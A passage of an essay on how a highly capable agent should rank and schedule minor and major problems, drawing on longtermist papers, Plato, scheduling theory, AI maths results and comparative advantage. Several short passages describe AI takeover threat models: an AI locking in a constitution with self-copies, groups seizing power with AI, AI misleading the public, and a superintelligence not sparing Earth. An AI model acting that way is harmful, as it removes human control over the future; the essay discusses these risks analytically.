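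Anyone who defends maxipok as a general policy needs a reason to think the second term is always close to zero. MacAskill and Assadi call the missing assumption Dichotomy: futures are almost certain to be either nearly worthless or extremely good, and nothing we do can put them in between. If that were true, it would make sense to care only about which of the two kinds of future we get.

Bostrom has suggested that any good enough civilisation will improve until it is close to ideal. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might discover what is morally right and not care, or might avoid moral arguments in case they changed his mind. Becoming very rich might satisfy his selfish desires and leave resources for his moral ones, but he could still have bad moral views and spend everything on temples to his favourite god.

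Value might also have an upper limit that many different futures would come close to. This has some intuitive appeal, since few people would give up a guaranteed world of a hundred billion happy people for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction. But the limit would have to be low enough for most futures to approach it and high enough that we haven't already done so. Badness doesn't seem to have a limit, since making a hell ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse. An agent could therefore do a great deal of good by making terrible futures less terrible, which doesn't fit a picture with only two outcomes.

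The third defence, which is harder to dismiss, is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost anything else people are likely to do with them, so a future without it would have almost no value by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about what future beings could experience, and the paper leaves the question open.

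### Shares of the future, and decisions that last

Different groups may control different shares of resources, even if the best use of those resources is vastly better than the rest. Suppose a group that uses resources in the best way controls 30 per cent of them, and everyone else produces almost nothing of value. The future is then worth 0.3 of the best possible one. Raising the group's share by one percentage point adds 0.01 to that value, while lowering extinction risk by one percentage point adds only 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. In this case, a small change in the group's share is worth more than three times as much as an equal change in extinction risk.

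But space could be divided among millions of groups instead of two. Their differences would then average out, the total would be hard to influence, and the best plan might still be to make sure humanity survives until the division. So the argument from shares is stronger if a few powers divide space than if nearly everyone gets a piece.

MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. If we give some weight to Dichotomy and some to the view that futures vary continuously, our overall expectations will include plenty of futures in the middle. They recognise that Dichotomy could still dominate the calculation, even if it is unlikely, if the best futures would be enormously better under it. They reply that the same reasoning would then favour a view on which the best use of resources is a hundred thousand times better than ordinary uses, then one on which it is ten billion times better, with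 no obvious place to stop.

None of this would matter if the effects of everything except extinction faded over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the right rule would then be to maximise the probability that some civilisation descended from ours survives, which still differs from maxipok. A civilisation built by an AI system that had killed everyone would count, so making AI safe would lose its special importance.

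But MacAskill and Assadi expect some things to last, and they consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. An advanced AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping backup copies of itself and checking that its goals hadn't changed. Space settlement could also lock in who owns what, if a group that holds a star system can defend it against a much stronger attacker. A decision made before either happens could become permanent in stages. For example, a dictator who holds power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and advanced AI might arrive in time for him to keep power forever.

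Such a lock-in might not be complete, because an AI system with fixed goals would keep learning about the world, and what it learnt could change how it interprets those goals. But even a partial lock-in lasting a few thousand years would be a large effect.

MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", which are events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Examples include setting the legal rights of digital beings and the rules for dividing up resources in space.

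### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom described maxipok as at best a rule of thumb, and maxipok's defenders emphasized this in the online discussion of the paper. Nobody expects a rule of thumb to be right every time, so a counterexample isn't enough to reject it. We should judge it by whether people who follow it do better than they would by following another rule they could realistically use, and the world government example doesn't show whether they do.

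A rule of thumb also needs only a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most lock-ins that take us away from the best futures leave us with less than a tenth of the value we could have had. They would then count as existential catastrophes, and someone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. The rule may also be easier to agree on. China, Russia and the United States might all promise not to do anything that could end the world, but they are unlikely to agree on which values should last forever.

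These are good points, and maxipok is probably still good advice for someone choosing between, say, a career in pandemic prevention and one in museum management. But they don't justify following it in cases like the world government, where the measure that prevents extinction also makes something else permanent. A highly capable agent is more likely than most to face such cases, because it could build such institutions. It may also be better at estimating both terms of the sum, and so have less need for a rule that ignores one of them.

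### Must a catastrophe kill everyone to matter this much?

The economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question a different part of the argument in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025). They accept that every good life counts equally, whenever it takes place, but doubt the argument's assumption about how the population would recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everybody is far greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent catastrophe. His argument assumes that the surviving 1 per cent would eventually rebuild the population.

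Whether the survivors of a disaster would repopulate the world depends on why people have children. If social norms determine family size, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves every later population half as large as it would have been. If scarce resources limit the population, the survivors have more land each, raise more children and fill the world again. This is the only one of three standard models in which the population clearly recovers. But in this model, permanently increasing the supply of resources also permanently increases the population, so preventing deaths is no longer the only way to get more future lives.

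In the remaining model, by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, parents weigh their own consumption against having children. A shortage of workers raises wages, so parents give up more earnings when they spend time raising children. With Alexandrie and Eden's chosen numbers, a disaster that kills more than about 13 per cent of people leads to an even larger proportional loss in the long run.

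One way to compare disasters is to divide the proportion of lives lost in the long run by the proportion lost at once. For extinction the ratio is 1. It would also be 1 for a nuclear war that killed half the population and destroyed half of all machines and buildings. Each survivor would have as much equipment to work with as before, so wages and family size would stay the same, and the population would remain half as large as it would otherwise have been.

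To show that this isn't only about wars, Alexandrie and Eden describe a way to buy a permanent increase in population. Saving a life with bednets costs about $5,000 and supplying the average amount of capital per person costs $40,000, so $45,000 adds one person without lowering anyone else's wages. The population then stays larger by the same proportion permanently, so if there would otherwise be 10²⁴ future lives, $100 spent this way adds about 2.75 × 10¹¹ more. That is over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemics, though less than their trillion for AI. Alexandrie and Eden don't recommend the scheme, which works only if the economic model holds for as long as humanity lasts.

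The ratio shows where money should go only if governments already spend sensibly on each risk, so that the last dollar spent on preventing each kind of disaster saves the same number of present lives. But Greaves and MacAskill's case depends partly on governments having neglected some of the worst risks. An agent also often can't separate work on mild outbreaks from work on ones that could kill everyone, because a better system for detecting new diseases helps against both.

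If Alexandrie and Eden are right, the disease in the table might deserve some of the attention that the catastrophe receives, since deaths now could mean fewer people at every later date. They give no similar reason to work on the form, which takes people ten minutes but doesn't affect the size of the population.

### What happens to minor problems

Under maxipok, a minor problem deserves attention only to the extent that solving it reduces existential risk. Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument supports a much more modest view. Under their "minimal longtermism", philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should put significantly more resources into reducing risks from technology, perhaps less than 2 per cent of world income. The argument doesn't apply to a transport minister deciding on bus routes, because she can't give the transport budget to AI safety researchers.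 It also doesn't apply to someone choosing what to have for breakfast.

On this view the world can put the largest risks first and still spend 98 per cent of its income on everything else, including routine work such as forms. But a highly capable agent that can choose any problem is in the philanthropist's position rather than the minister's. The fact that most of the world's work should carry on as usual doesn't justify the agent spending two hours on a form.

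On a more ambitious view, which Greaves and Tarsney call "expansive longtermism", the far future is decisive in almost every choice. They offer the "many levers" argument for it. For example, a nutritious breakfast makes someone more productive, which slightly raises economic growth, which probably affects the far future for better or worse. If the stakes are large enough, even that tiny effect could outweigh how the breakfast tastes.

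Correcting the form, for example, saves a million people ten minutes each, or more than 160,000 hours. Suppose they spend one in every 10,000 of those hours working on the catastrophe, and are a tenth as productive as the agent. They would do as much as the agent could in about 1.7 hours, which nearly makes up for the two hours it spent on the form. But nobody knows whether the right fraction is one in 10,000 or one in ten million, and in the second case the effect is negligible. Greaves and Tarsney themselves don't endorse the expansive view and consider the arguments for it much more speculative.

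Lock-in gives a more specific reason to work on some small problems. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests adding clauses to major treaties that require governments to reauthorise them after a time. Such a clause would make almost no difference to most people alive today. But if omitting it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of locking in a bad rule that would make the future 0.1 per cent less valuable, the expected loss is one millionth of the future's value. If the agent can prevent this by spending two hours drafting the clause, each hour does five times as much good as an hour of its work on the catastrophe, which lowers the risk of that catastrophe by 1 in ten million.

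The size of the future does not affect that comparison, because it multiplies both sides. It does matter for the form, because anyone can correct the form next year, after one more year of annoyance, and later AI systems might correct it with almost no effort. An agent that takes lock-in seriously would therefore sort small problems by how hard they will be to fix later.

Greaves and Tarsney are wary of claims like the one about the clause. People have tried to improve values and institutions for thousands of years, often in opposite directions, and it is unclear what would make an improvement last the way extinction does. They suggest that we should perhaps start by assuming that any one choice has an extremely small effect on humanity's long-term prospects, and revise that assumption only slightly when the evidence is ambiguous. If so, a 1 in 1,000 chance of lock-in is probably far too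 high an estimate for an ordinary treaty, though it would be more plausible for one that no later government could amend.

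## Neglect nothing, and decide only the order

An agent that ranks problems by value per hour, or that puts the largest risks first, leaves some problems unsolved because it runs out of time. An agent with unlimited time and power would not have that reason to leave any unsolved. Ancient philosophers argued about such an agent when they asked whether the gods look after small matters as well as great ones. Plato held that a good and powerful being neglects nothing, and much of his argument would apply to any agent that could do everything.

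### Plato's argument

In Book X of Plato's *Laws* (translated by R. G. Bury, 1926), an unnamed Athenian addresses a young man who believes that gods exist but ignore human affairs. The young man has seen wicked people reach old age and leave grandchildren in the highest offices. He doesn't want to blame the gods for this, so he concludes that they aren't paying attention.

The Athenian first gets his opponent to agree that the gods are good, that they know, see and hear everything, and that they can do whatever any mortal or immortal can do. He then argues that anyone who looks after the great parts of something and neglects the small ones either thinks the small parts make no difference to the whole, or knows they matter and is too lazy to bother. The gods can't be mistaken about what matters, because they know everything. They can't be lazy, because laziness comes from cowardice and good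 beings aren't cowards. Nor do they give in to pleasure or pain, as people do, when they see what would be better. Since they also have the power to look after the small parts, they wouldn't neglect them.

The young man could still reply that the gods neglect small things because they know that small things don't need their attention. The Athenian answers that human beings belong to the gods, and a good owner looks after possessions of every size. Small things are harder to see than large ones but easier to control, so gods who manage the heavens can't claim that small things are too difficult. Neglecting the small parts also damages the whole. A physician who treats only the large parts of a body won't make the patient well, and masons say that big stones don't lie well without little ones. Finally, the better a craftsman is, the more precisely he finishes both small and great tasks, using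 the same skill for each, so a god who attended only to great things would be worse at his work than a good mason.

The physician and the mason give an agent a reason to look after small things that larger things depend on. This reason applies to the puzzle in the table, because solving it halves the work on the disease. It doesn't apply to the form, because the ten minutes that a million people each waste on it don't make the disease any harder to cure.

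Plato relies on a comparison with craftsmen, whose care has limits. A good mason finishes every joint in his own wall, but he doesn't go round repairing other people's. The comparison supports neglecting nothing only if everything is the agent's job, which is why it matters to Plato that all mortal creatures belong to the gods. Hardly anyone would say that everything is the job of a charity or an AI system.

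Plato also makes an exception for limited power. He writes that when it is impossible to look after everything, a god or a human being who fails to look after what is beyond their power isn't neglecting it. The exception seems to cover a surgeon who has forty patients and time for ten, because she can operate on any one of them but not on all forty. It also covers an agent with 2,003 hours and more work than fits in them. But it excuses the surgeon only for leaving thirty patients untreated, and she still has to choose the right ten.

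An agent can attend to small cases by setting a good general rule that covers them. Even the gods in Plato's Laws work this way. The Athenian compares them to a draughts player who only has to move souls that improve to better places and souls that get worse to worse ones. He says that if the gods had to reshape each thing separately, they would have countless things to handle. Similarly, someone who corrects the template for ten thousand government forms attends to all of them without having to read each one.

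### The Stoics' kings

In Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods*, from 45 BC, the Stoic Balbus defends neglect. He believes that the gods care for human beings, so he has to explain why storms ruin the crops of good people. He answers that the gods attend to great things and neglect small ones, so hail on a vineyard is no sign that a god hates or has forgotten its owner.

Cotta, who speaks for the sceptics of Plato's Academy, restates this defence by comparing the gods to kings, who don't attend to every trifle in their kingdoms either. He replies that he had complained about his uncle Publius Rutilius, an innocent man living in exile, and that exile is a much greater loss than a damaged farm. He also rejects the comparison, because a king who knowingly overlooks a wrong is greatly at fault, and a god can't use a king's excuse of not knowing about it.

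Cotta and Plato agree that a being who knows everything can't use ignorance as an excuse for neglect. Plato concludes that the gods neglect nothing, while Cotta concludes that the Stoics haven't shown that the gods care about us.

Balbus's defence works better for kings, who have only so many hours in a day. But it treats a loss as small because it is small for the kingdom, when a ruined vineyard may have been everything its owner had. By the earlier distinction between kinds of small problem, hail on one farm affects few people but isn't minor. An agent that has to save a city first can reasonably leave the farm until later, but it shouldn't tell the farmer that nothing much has happened.

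### What more speed changes

Some agents have powers between those of a god and a king, very large but finite. Suppose the agent with the four problems becomes a hundred times faster. The 3,003 hours of work on its list now take about 30 hours, even if it gains nothing from solving the puzzle. With 2,003 hours available, it can finish everything and have more than 1,900 hours left. It no longer has to worry that a minor problem will push out a major one. It only has to decide the order, which still matters because people are waiting for each result.

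The standard answer to that question comes from factory scheduling. In *Various Optimizers for Single-Stage Production* (1956), Wayne E. Smith considered a single machine that must do several jobs one at a time. Each job takes a known number of hours, p, and costs w units for every hour until it is finished. Smith proved that the total cost of delay is lowest if the machine does the jobs from highest to lowest w/p, the hourly cost of delay divided by the hours of work.

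The proof swaps two neighbouring jobs. Suppose the machine reaches the pair at time t. If job 1 goes first, the two jobs cost

w₁(t + p₁) + w₂(t + p₁ + p₂).

If job 2 goes first, they cost

w₂(t + p₂) + w₁(t + p₁ + p₂).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

w₂p₁ − w₁p₂.

Putting job 1 first lowers the total when this is negative, which happens when w₁/p₁ is greater than w₂/p₂. The swap doesn't affect any other job, because earlier jobs have already finished and later ones start after both jobs in the pair, whichever goes first. Any queue that isn't in order of w/p contains a neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the total. Repeating this eventually puts the queue in Smith's order, so no other order has a lower total.

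For example, suppose a 2-hour job loses 1 unit of value for every hour of delay, and a 1,000-hour job loses 100. The long job is a hundred times as urgent, but its hourly loss per hour of work is only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the short one. Doing the short job first delays the long one by 2 hours, which loses 200 units. Doing the long job first delays the short one by 1,000 hours, which loses 1,000 units, or 800 more.

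Smith's ratio resembles value per hour, but it counts what people lose by waiting instead of what they gain in the end. The two give the same order when every problem loses the same share of its value with each hour of delay, but the orders can differ when some problems lose value faster than others. Working out who wrote an anonymous medieval poem might be worth much more than fixing a burst pipe. But the answer will be worth about as much next year, while the pipe does more damage every minute, so the agent can fix the pipe first and leave the poem until last.

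Making the agent a hundred times faster divides every p by the same number, so the right order stays the same but matters less. In the example, the long job now takes 10 hours and the short one just over a minute, so choosing the right order saves 8 units instead of 800.

### When there is a deadline

Smith's rule assumes that each hour of delay does as much harm as the one before, which isn't true when a job has a deadline. Suppose the 1,000-hour job becomes useless if the agent finishes it after hour 1,001. Missing that deadline would lose 50,000 units. Smith's order would finish the job at hour 1,002, so the agent should do it first and accept losing an extra 800 units to delay.

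The same thing happens with the four problems at ordinary speed, even if the agent has time for all of them. Working on the disease produces more value per hour than working on the catastrophe. But the disease takes 2,000 hours, and work on the catastrophe becomes useless after hour 1,500, so the catastrophe has to come first. The hundred-times-faster agent doesn't face this conflict, because it finishes the whole list by about hour 30.

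If the agent cares only about meeting deadlines, it should do the jobs in order of deadline, earliest first. James R. Jackson proved in 1955 that this makes the worst lateness as small as possible, so if any order meets every deadline, this one does. Swapping two neighbouring jobs that are in the wrong order also proves this. Before the swap, the job with the earlier deadline finishes second. After the swap, the other job finishes at that same time, but it is less late because its deadline is later.

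Usually the agent cares about both deadlines and delay. If an hour of delay is equally bad for every job, and some order meets all the deadlines, Smith's paper gives a method that works backwards. The agent finds the jobs that could finish last without missing their deadlines, puts the longest of them last, and repeats this for the remaining jobs.

Suppose job A takes 2 hours, job B takes 5 and job C takes 1, and only B has a deadline, at hour 6. All three together take 8 hours, so B can't be last. A is longer than C, so A goes last. B and C together take 6 hours, so C can go first and B will still meet its deadline. The jobs finish at hours 1, 6 and 8, for a total wait of 15 hours. Without the deadline, the order would be C, A, B, and the total would be 12. When there are deadlines and delay matters more for some jobs than others, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best order,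 though an agent with a short list can compare the possible orders.

### A queue that never empties

An agent can decide only the order of its problems, and neglect none, only if it eventually reaches the end of its list. If new problems add 30 hours of work a day and the agent can work for 24, then 6 hours of work go undone every day, whatever the order.

An agent with just enough time to keep up with new work may never get to some problems either. Suppose a new 2-hour job arrives every two hours, and delaying one does 1 unit of harm per hour. Smith's rule puts every one of these jobs ahead of the 1,000-hour job, which never starts, so its delay does 100 units of harm an hour forever. The agent can't do better by stopping to do the long job. During those 1,000 hours, 500 short jobs build up, and it can never clear them because new jobs take all its time. Their delay does 500 units of harm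 an hour from then on.

People waiting for the long job would see no difference between putting it last and neglecting it, even if the agent says it has only postponed it. This matters for a highly capable agent because working faster tends to lengthen its list of problems. Once it can solve a problem with little effort, people have a reason to bring it others that they never thought worth mentioning. So an agent made faster would probably soon have to choose among problems again.

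### Leaving problems to later AI

Some problems will take fewer hours to solve if the agent waits. Correcting the form takes two hours today. If AI a year from now could do it in a hundredth of that time, waiting would save 1.98 hours but prolong the annoyance by a year. Suppose that extra year of annoyance accounts for all 20 units. If the agent's next-best use of an hour is worth 1 unit, waiting saves about 2 units and loses 20, so the agent should correct the form now. But if an hour of work on the catastrophe is worth 1,000 units, as it was with 10 billion units at stake, waiting saves 1,980 units and loses 20, so the form should wait.

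In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask which of the world's large problems people can leave to AI. They expect AI that can do research to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They first consider a sceptic who thinks making AI safe is the only problem worth working on now. The sceptic argues that superintelligent AI will take over if it has the wrong goals, so nothing else will matter, and that it can solve all our other problems if it has the right ones.

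MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, someone who searches for new drugs by hand today helps mainly the patients who fall ill before it does, because the AI's discoveries will then far outweigh the earlier ones. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technologies that change what people want, because they expect both to come late. They would still like a few people to become experts in these technologies.

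Other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group could use moderately advanced AI to take control of a country. If they succeed, a later superintelligence won't help restore the balance of power, because they will control it too. AI may also become good enough to mislead the public before it is good enough to help govern such uses.

Sometimes the chance to solve a problem comes well before the problem itself. Governments are writing rules on autonomous weapons now, and those rules could affect how many armed drones countries build later. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians elected now may still be in office when the problem arrives. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance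 of all of them, because additional resources are worth less to a country the more it already has. They would have to agree to this split before either has superintelligence, because the one that gets it no longer has a reason to share.

Early work can also make the help arrive sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of procurement rules that stop officials from using advanced AI at critical moments. Like solving the puzzle, changing such a rule affects how quickly the agent, or someone else, can solve larger problems, even though it would look to most people like a dull, minor administrative task.

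People who prepare early may prepare for the wrong things. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next century's challenges would have missed many of them. They therefore favour work that improves decisions in general, such as AI tools for checking arguments, which could help with problems nobody has thought of. The case for working on any particular challenge is weaker.

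It is also unclear how long treaties will keep taking years to negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that superintelligence wouldn't necessarily speed up negotiations dramatically, but elsewhere they suggest that AI diplomats could broker deals that rivals can't reach today. If so, some of these windows may stay open longer than they expect.

A bad rule can also last as long as a good one. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major agreement on outer space has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. Whoever writes the next one will know less about space settlement than later generations or AI systems, and could bind them to a mistake. An agreement to delay is safer. They suggest a temporary ban on sending probes to settle other star systems, which would leave the main decision to people who know more.

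An agent that accepts the argument would do a small job now only if delay would do a lot of harm, if the job will get harder, or if doing it speeds up other work. It would leave other small jobs until they take almost no effort. None of these exceptions applies to the form.

### How cheap is attention to neglected problems?

Mathematics is one of the few fields where anyone can measure how close that point is. It has long lists of unsolved problems, many of which hardly anybody has worked on, and computers can check answers written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs.

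Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, has catalogued on a website 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. In August 2026, when 652 of them were still open, the research organisation Epoch AI asked Bloom for a selection, and he picked 68 that he considered both important and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the results of giving five AI models one attempt each at every problem, without human help, on a budget of $300 and with 72 hours of working time.

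Only GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that Epoch ran before its release, solved any. It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247, in about 15 hours each. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper on the test, notes that earlier announcements of AI solutions gave no such success rate, because companies reported their successes but not their failures or costs. The paper puts the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000 ($300 divided by a success rate of 3 per cent).

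Further attempts were much less productive. Epoch tried the same problems again with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test, so the three extra solutions cost over $65,000 each. Nearly all of that money went on failures. The cost of a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to the cost of solving every problem on the list.

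By 29 October, though, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch doesn't list costs for outside solutions, so it isn't clear whether each one became cheaper or OpenAI spent more. Either way, an agent that paid $67,000 for one of these proofs in August might have got it free by waiting two months.

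A set of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work on number patterns, is a better test of what happens to neglected problems than the 68 problems, most of which mathematicians had already worked hard on. *OEIS Open* (2026), which uses the set to compare AI models, says most of the conjectures have probably received little attention. The Decoder, in *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* (2026), reports that a Google DeepMind system proved 44 of them, or 9 per cent. The system also solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5 per cent, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for each problem attempted, each solution cost about $3,400 for the sequence conjectures and almost $12,000 for the Erdős problems.

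The second figure is probably too low. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine solutions covered only seven separate problems, because some were parts or variants of others, and that four of the seven were clear successes. On that count, each cost more than $26,000.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes another sweep, in which AI screened 700 Erdős conjectures and human experts evaluated the results. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) counts 13 of some 700 as resolved, or just under 2 per cent.

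| Problems attempted | Number | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Erdős problems, one attempt each by GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| Erdős problems, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Erdős problems, AI screening with expert review | about 700 | 13 | 2% |
| Conjectures about number sequences, AlphaProof Nexus | 492 | 44 | 9% |

The rates show that an agent can now afford to try a whole list of problems, but not which problems are easiest, because the systems and budgets differ. One attempt at each of the 652 open Erdős problems, at $300 a time, would cost less than $200,000. But an attempt with a 9 per cent chance of success is worth $300 only if a solution is worth more than about $3,400, and many conjectures about number sequences may not be worth that much.

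Some problems seem to have stayed open mainly because nobody tried them. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and had been forgotten by mathematicians until his website listed them, and that the solutions were simple variations on known methods. Others, such as the unit distance conjecture, were famous and had been the subject of many papers.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from Astra on problems whose main result, according to the company, had seen no progress for at least a decade. Zvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an observer who pointed out that two older models had since proved one of the results in an ordinary chat window. They might have done so earlier if someone had asked, but whoever did ask already knew that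 AI could solve the problem, which is a useful hint.

### The human work that remains

Plato's remark that small things are harder to see than great ones fits these results. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. Bloom had started cataloguing Erdős's problems three years earlier. Someone also had to translate each one into Lean and check that the translation stated the intended problem.

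An agent risks answering the wrong question. *ProofCouncil* (2026) asked mathematicians at ETH Zurich for open problems and ran an AI system on those and some Erdős problems, at about $213 per attempt. The mathematicians who supplied the problems then judged the answers. Eight answers contained partial progress, and four had no apparent errors but achieved little. Two were correct solutions to easier problems than the mathematicians had posed. A computer could have approved both proofs if the system had translated the easier problems into Lean.

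Proofs in ordinary language take even more checking. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems its contributors have solved but not published, 30 experts reviewed 39 proofs, with two or three assigned to each. They will have to repeat this work for every new AI system. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, a review of papers by people who used AI in their research, found 717 records of open problems, of which 103 remained open and 93 were partly solved. An AI system assigned those labels from the authors' descriptions, so nobody has independently confirmed that the others are solved.

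Lean can make checking for errors very fast. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so it was hardly neglected. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, yet Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified it within a day. Understanding the proof will take longer, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

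A correct proof can also be less original than it looks. Scientific American reports that experts who read the nearly 250 pages behind OpenAI's ten results found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. *From Solvers to Research* summarises a public register of AI work on Erdős problems, which has 24 problems where people found comparable work in the literature only after the AI had produced its result. A solution that already exists may still be useful to someone who couldn't find it, but the agent has spent its effort on a problem that wasn't really open.

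Most minor problems are harder to check than a theorem. No program can confirm that a new version of a public form is lawful, or that the people who have to fill it in will understand it. Suppose the agent takes 90 minutes to correct the form and an official takes 30 minutes to approve it. Making the agent a hundred times faster reduces its part to 54 seconds, but the whole job still takes almost 31 minutes, which is only about four times as fast as before. Officials would need 500 hours to approve a thousand such forms.

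If approvals are the bottleneck, the agent has to ration the officials' hours. It can still use Smith's rule, but p should be the time an official needs to check each job. A correction that takes a minute to approve should go ahead of an equally urgent one that takes a day, even if the agent found both equally easy.

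## Leave minor problems to others

The officials who approve a corrected form could probably have corrected it themselves. They would have taken longer, but the agent could have spent its two hours on the disease. A highly capable agent has three reasons to leave minor problems alone, and they apply in different cases.

The agent's time may be worth more elsewhere, which is a reason to leave a minor problem even if nobody else can solve it and it stays unsolved. Someone else may also be relatively better placed to solve it, which frees the agent to do something more useful. Finally, people may benefit from solving their own problems, so even an agent with unlimited time has reason to leave some alone. For example, a parent who has a free evening and understands fractions still shouldn't do a child's homework.

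### Who gives up least

A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do it than anyone else would, even if someone else does it faster. The idea comes from the economist David Ricardo, who used it to explain why countries trade. Suppose an agent can solve 100 large problems or 1,000 small ones in a day, or any mix in between. The people around it can together solve 1 large problem or 50 small ones.

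| | Large problems a day | Small problems a day | Large problems given up for each small one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| People | 1 | 50 | 0.02 |

The agent solves large problems a hundred times as fast as the people do, and small ones twenty times as fast. But in the time it takes to solve a small problem, the agent could do a tenth of a large one, while the people could do only a fiftieth, so they have the comparative advantage in small problems.

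If the agent works only on large problems and the people only on small ones, together they solve 100 large and 50 small problems in a day. If they swap, the people spend the day solving one large problem, while the agent solves the 50 small ones in a twentieth of its day and 95 large ones in the rest. They then solve 96 large problems and 50 small ones, which is four fewer large problems than before.

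This shows who should solve the first 50 small problems, but it doesn't show whether the agent should solve any. If there are 300, the agent can solve the other 250 by giving up 25 large ones, which is worthwhile if a small problem is worth more than a tenth of a large one. If there are only 60 large problems, the agent can solve them all and still have two-fifths of its day left, enough to solve 400 small ones.

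The agent should leave a minor problem to others only if they are likely enough to fix it. In the earlier table, correcting the form was worth 10 units for each hour of the agent's time, and working on the disease was worth 2.5. If there is a 50 per cent chance that someone else would correct the form just as soon, the agent adds only 5 units an hour by correcting it, which is still more than it would add by working on the disease. The chance has to be above 75 per cent before the agent should work on the disease instead.

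### When explaining takes longer than doing

Leaving a problem to others costs the agent nothing if they would deal with it anyway, as most people oil their own squeaking doors. Delegating is different, because the agent has to explain the job and check the result. It saves time only if

b/n + c + q × s < s,

where s is the time the agent would take to solve the problem itself, b is the time it spends on a briefing, n is the number of jobs the briefing covers, c is the time it spends checking each job, and q is the chance that it has to redo the work.

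Suppose the agent could correct the form in 120 minutes. Briefing an official takes 20 minutes, checking the official's draft takes 40, and there is a one in four chance that the agent then has to do the whole job itself. Delegating therefore takes 20 + 40 + 30 = 90 minutes of the agent's time on average, which saves half an hour. If the agent becomes ten times faster at correcting forms but no faster at briefing or checking, delegating takes 63 minutes and doing the job takes 12. An agent that is faster at the job itself therefore has less reason to delegate it.

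Briefing and checking might speed up too. A computer program could write instructions in a second and do something else while the official reads them. One briefing can also cover many jobs. If it covers 100 forms and each draft takes 4 minutes to check, delegating takes 0.2 + 4 + 3 = 7.2 minutes a form, again less than 12. So a very fast agent should probably delegate whole types of work and do one-off jobs itself.

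A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds delay and lower quality to these drawbacks and suggests that human help could be worth less than nothing to a superintelligence. The commenter compares human help to a toddler's offer to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler may well have the comparative advantage, having no other work to give up, but the parent still has to supervise and may have to throw the dinner away.

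The same commenter notes that the usual theory doesn't allow for workers who can copy themselves. An agent that could start a new copy for every small problem wouldn't have to take any time from the large ones. But copies need computers, and Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) argues that scarce computing power will force machines to specialise. If the chips that run a copy on faulty forms could have run one on the disease, working on the forms still takes effort away from the disease. The case for leaving small problems to people therefore weakens as chips become less scarce.

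### A little sunlight

People sometimes expect a very powerful agent to look after small matters because it could do so with almost none of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against one version of this idea, the claim that superintelligent AI will leave Earth alone because the Solar System has so much else in it.

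He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, and asks what it would lose by leaving a gap so that light still reaches Earth. If r is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, Earth intercepts

πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ / 1.5 × 10¹¹)² / 4 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's light. The gap would therefore cost the AI about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of its income. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods businessman, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. A low cost gives an agent no reason to pay it unless the agent cares at least a little about whoever benefits.

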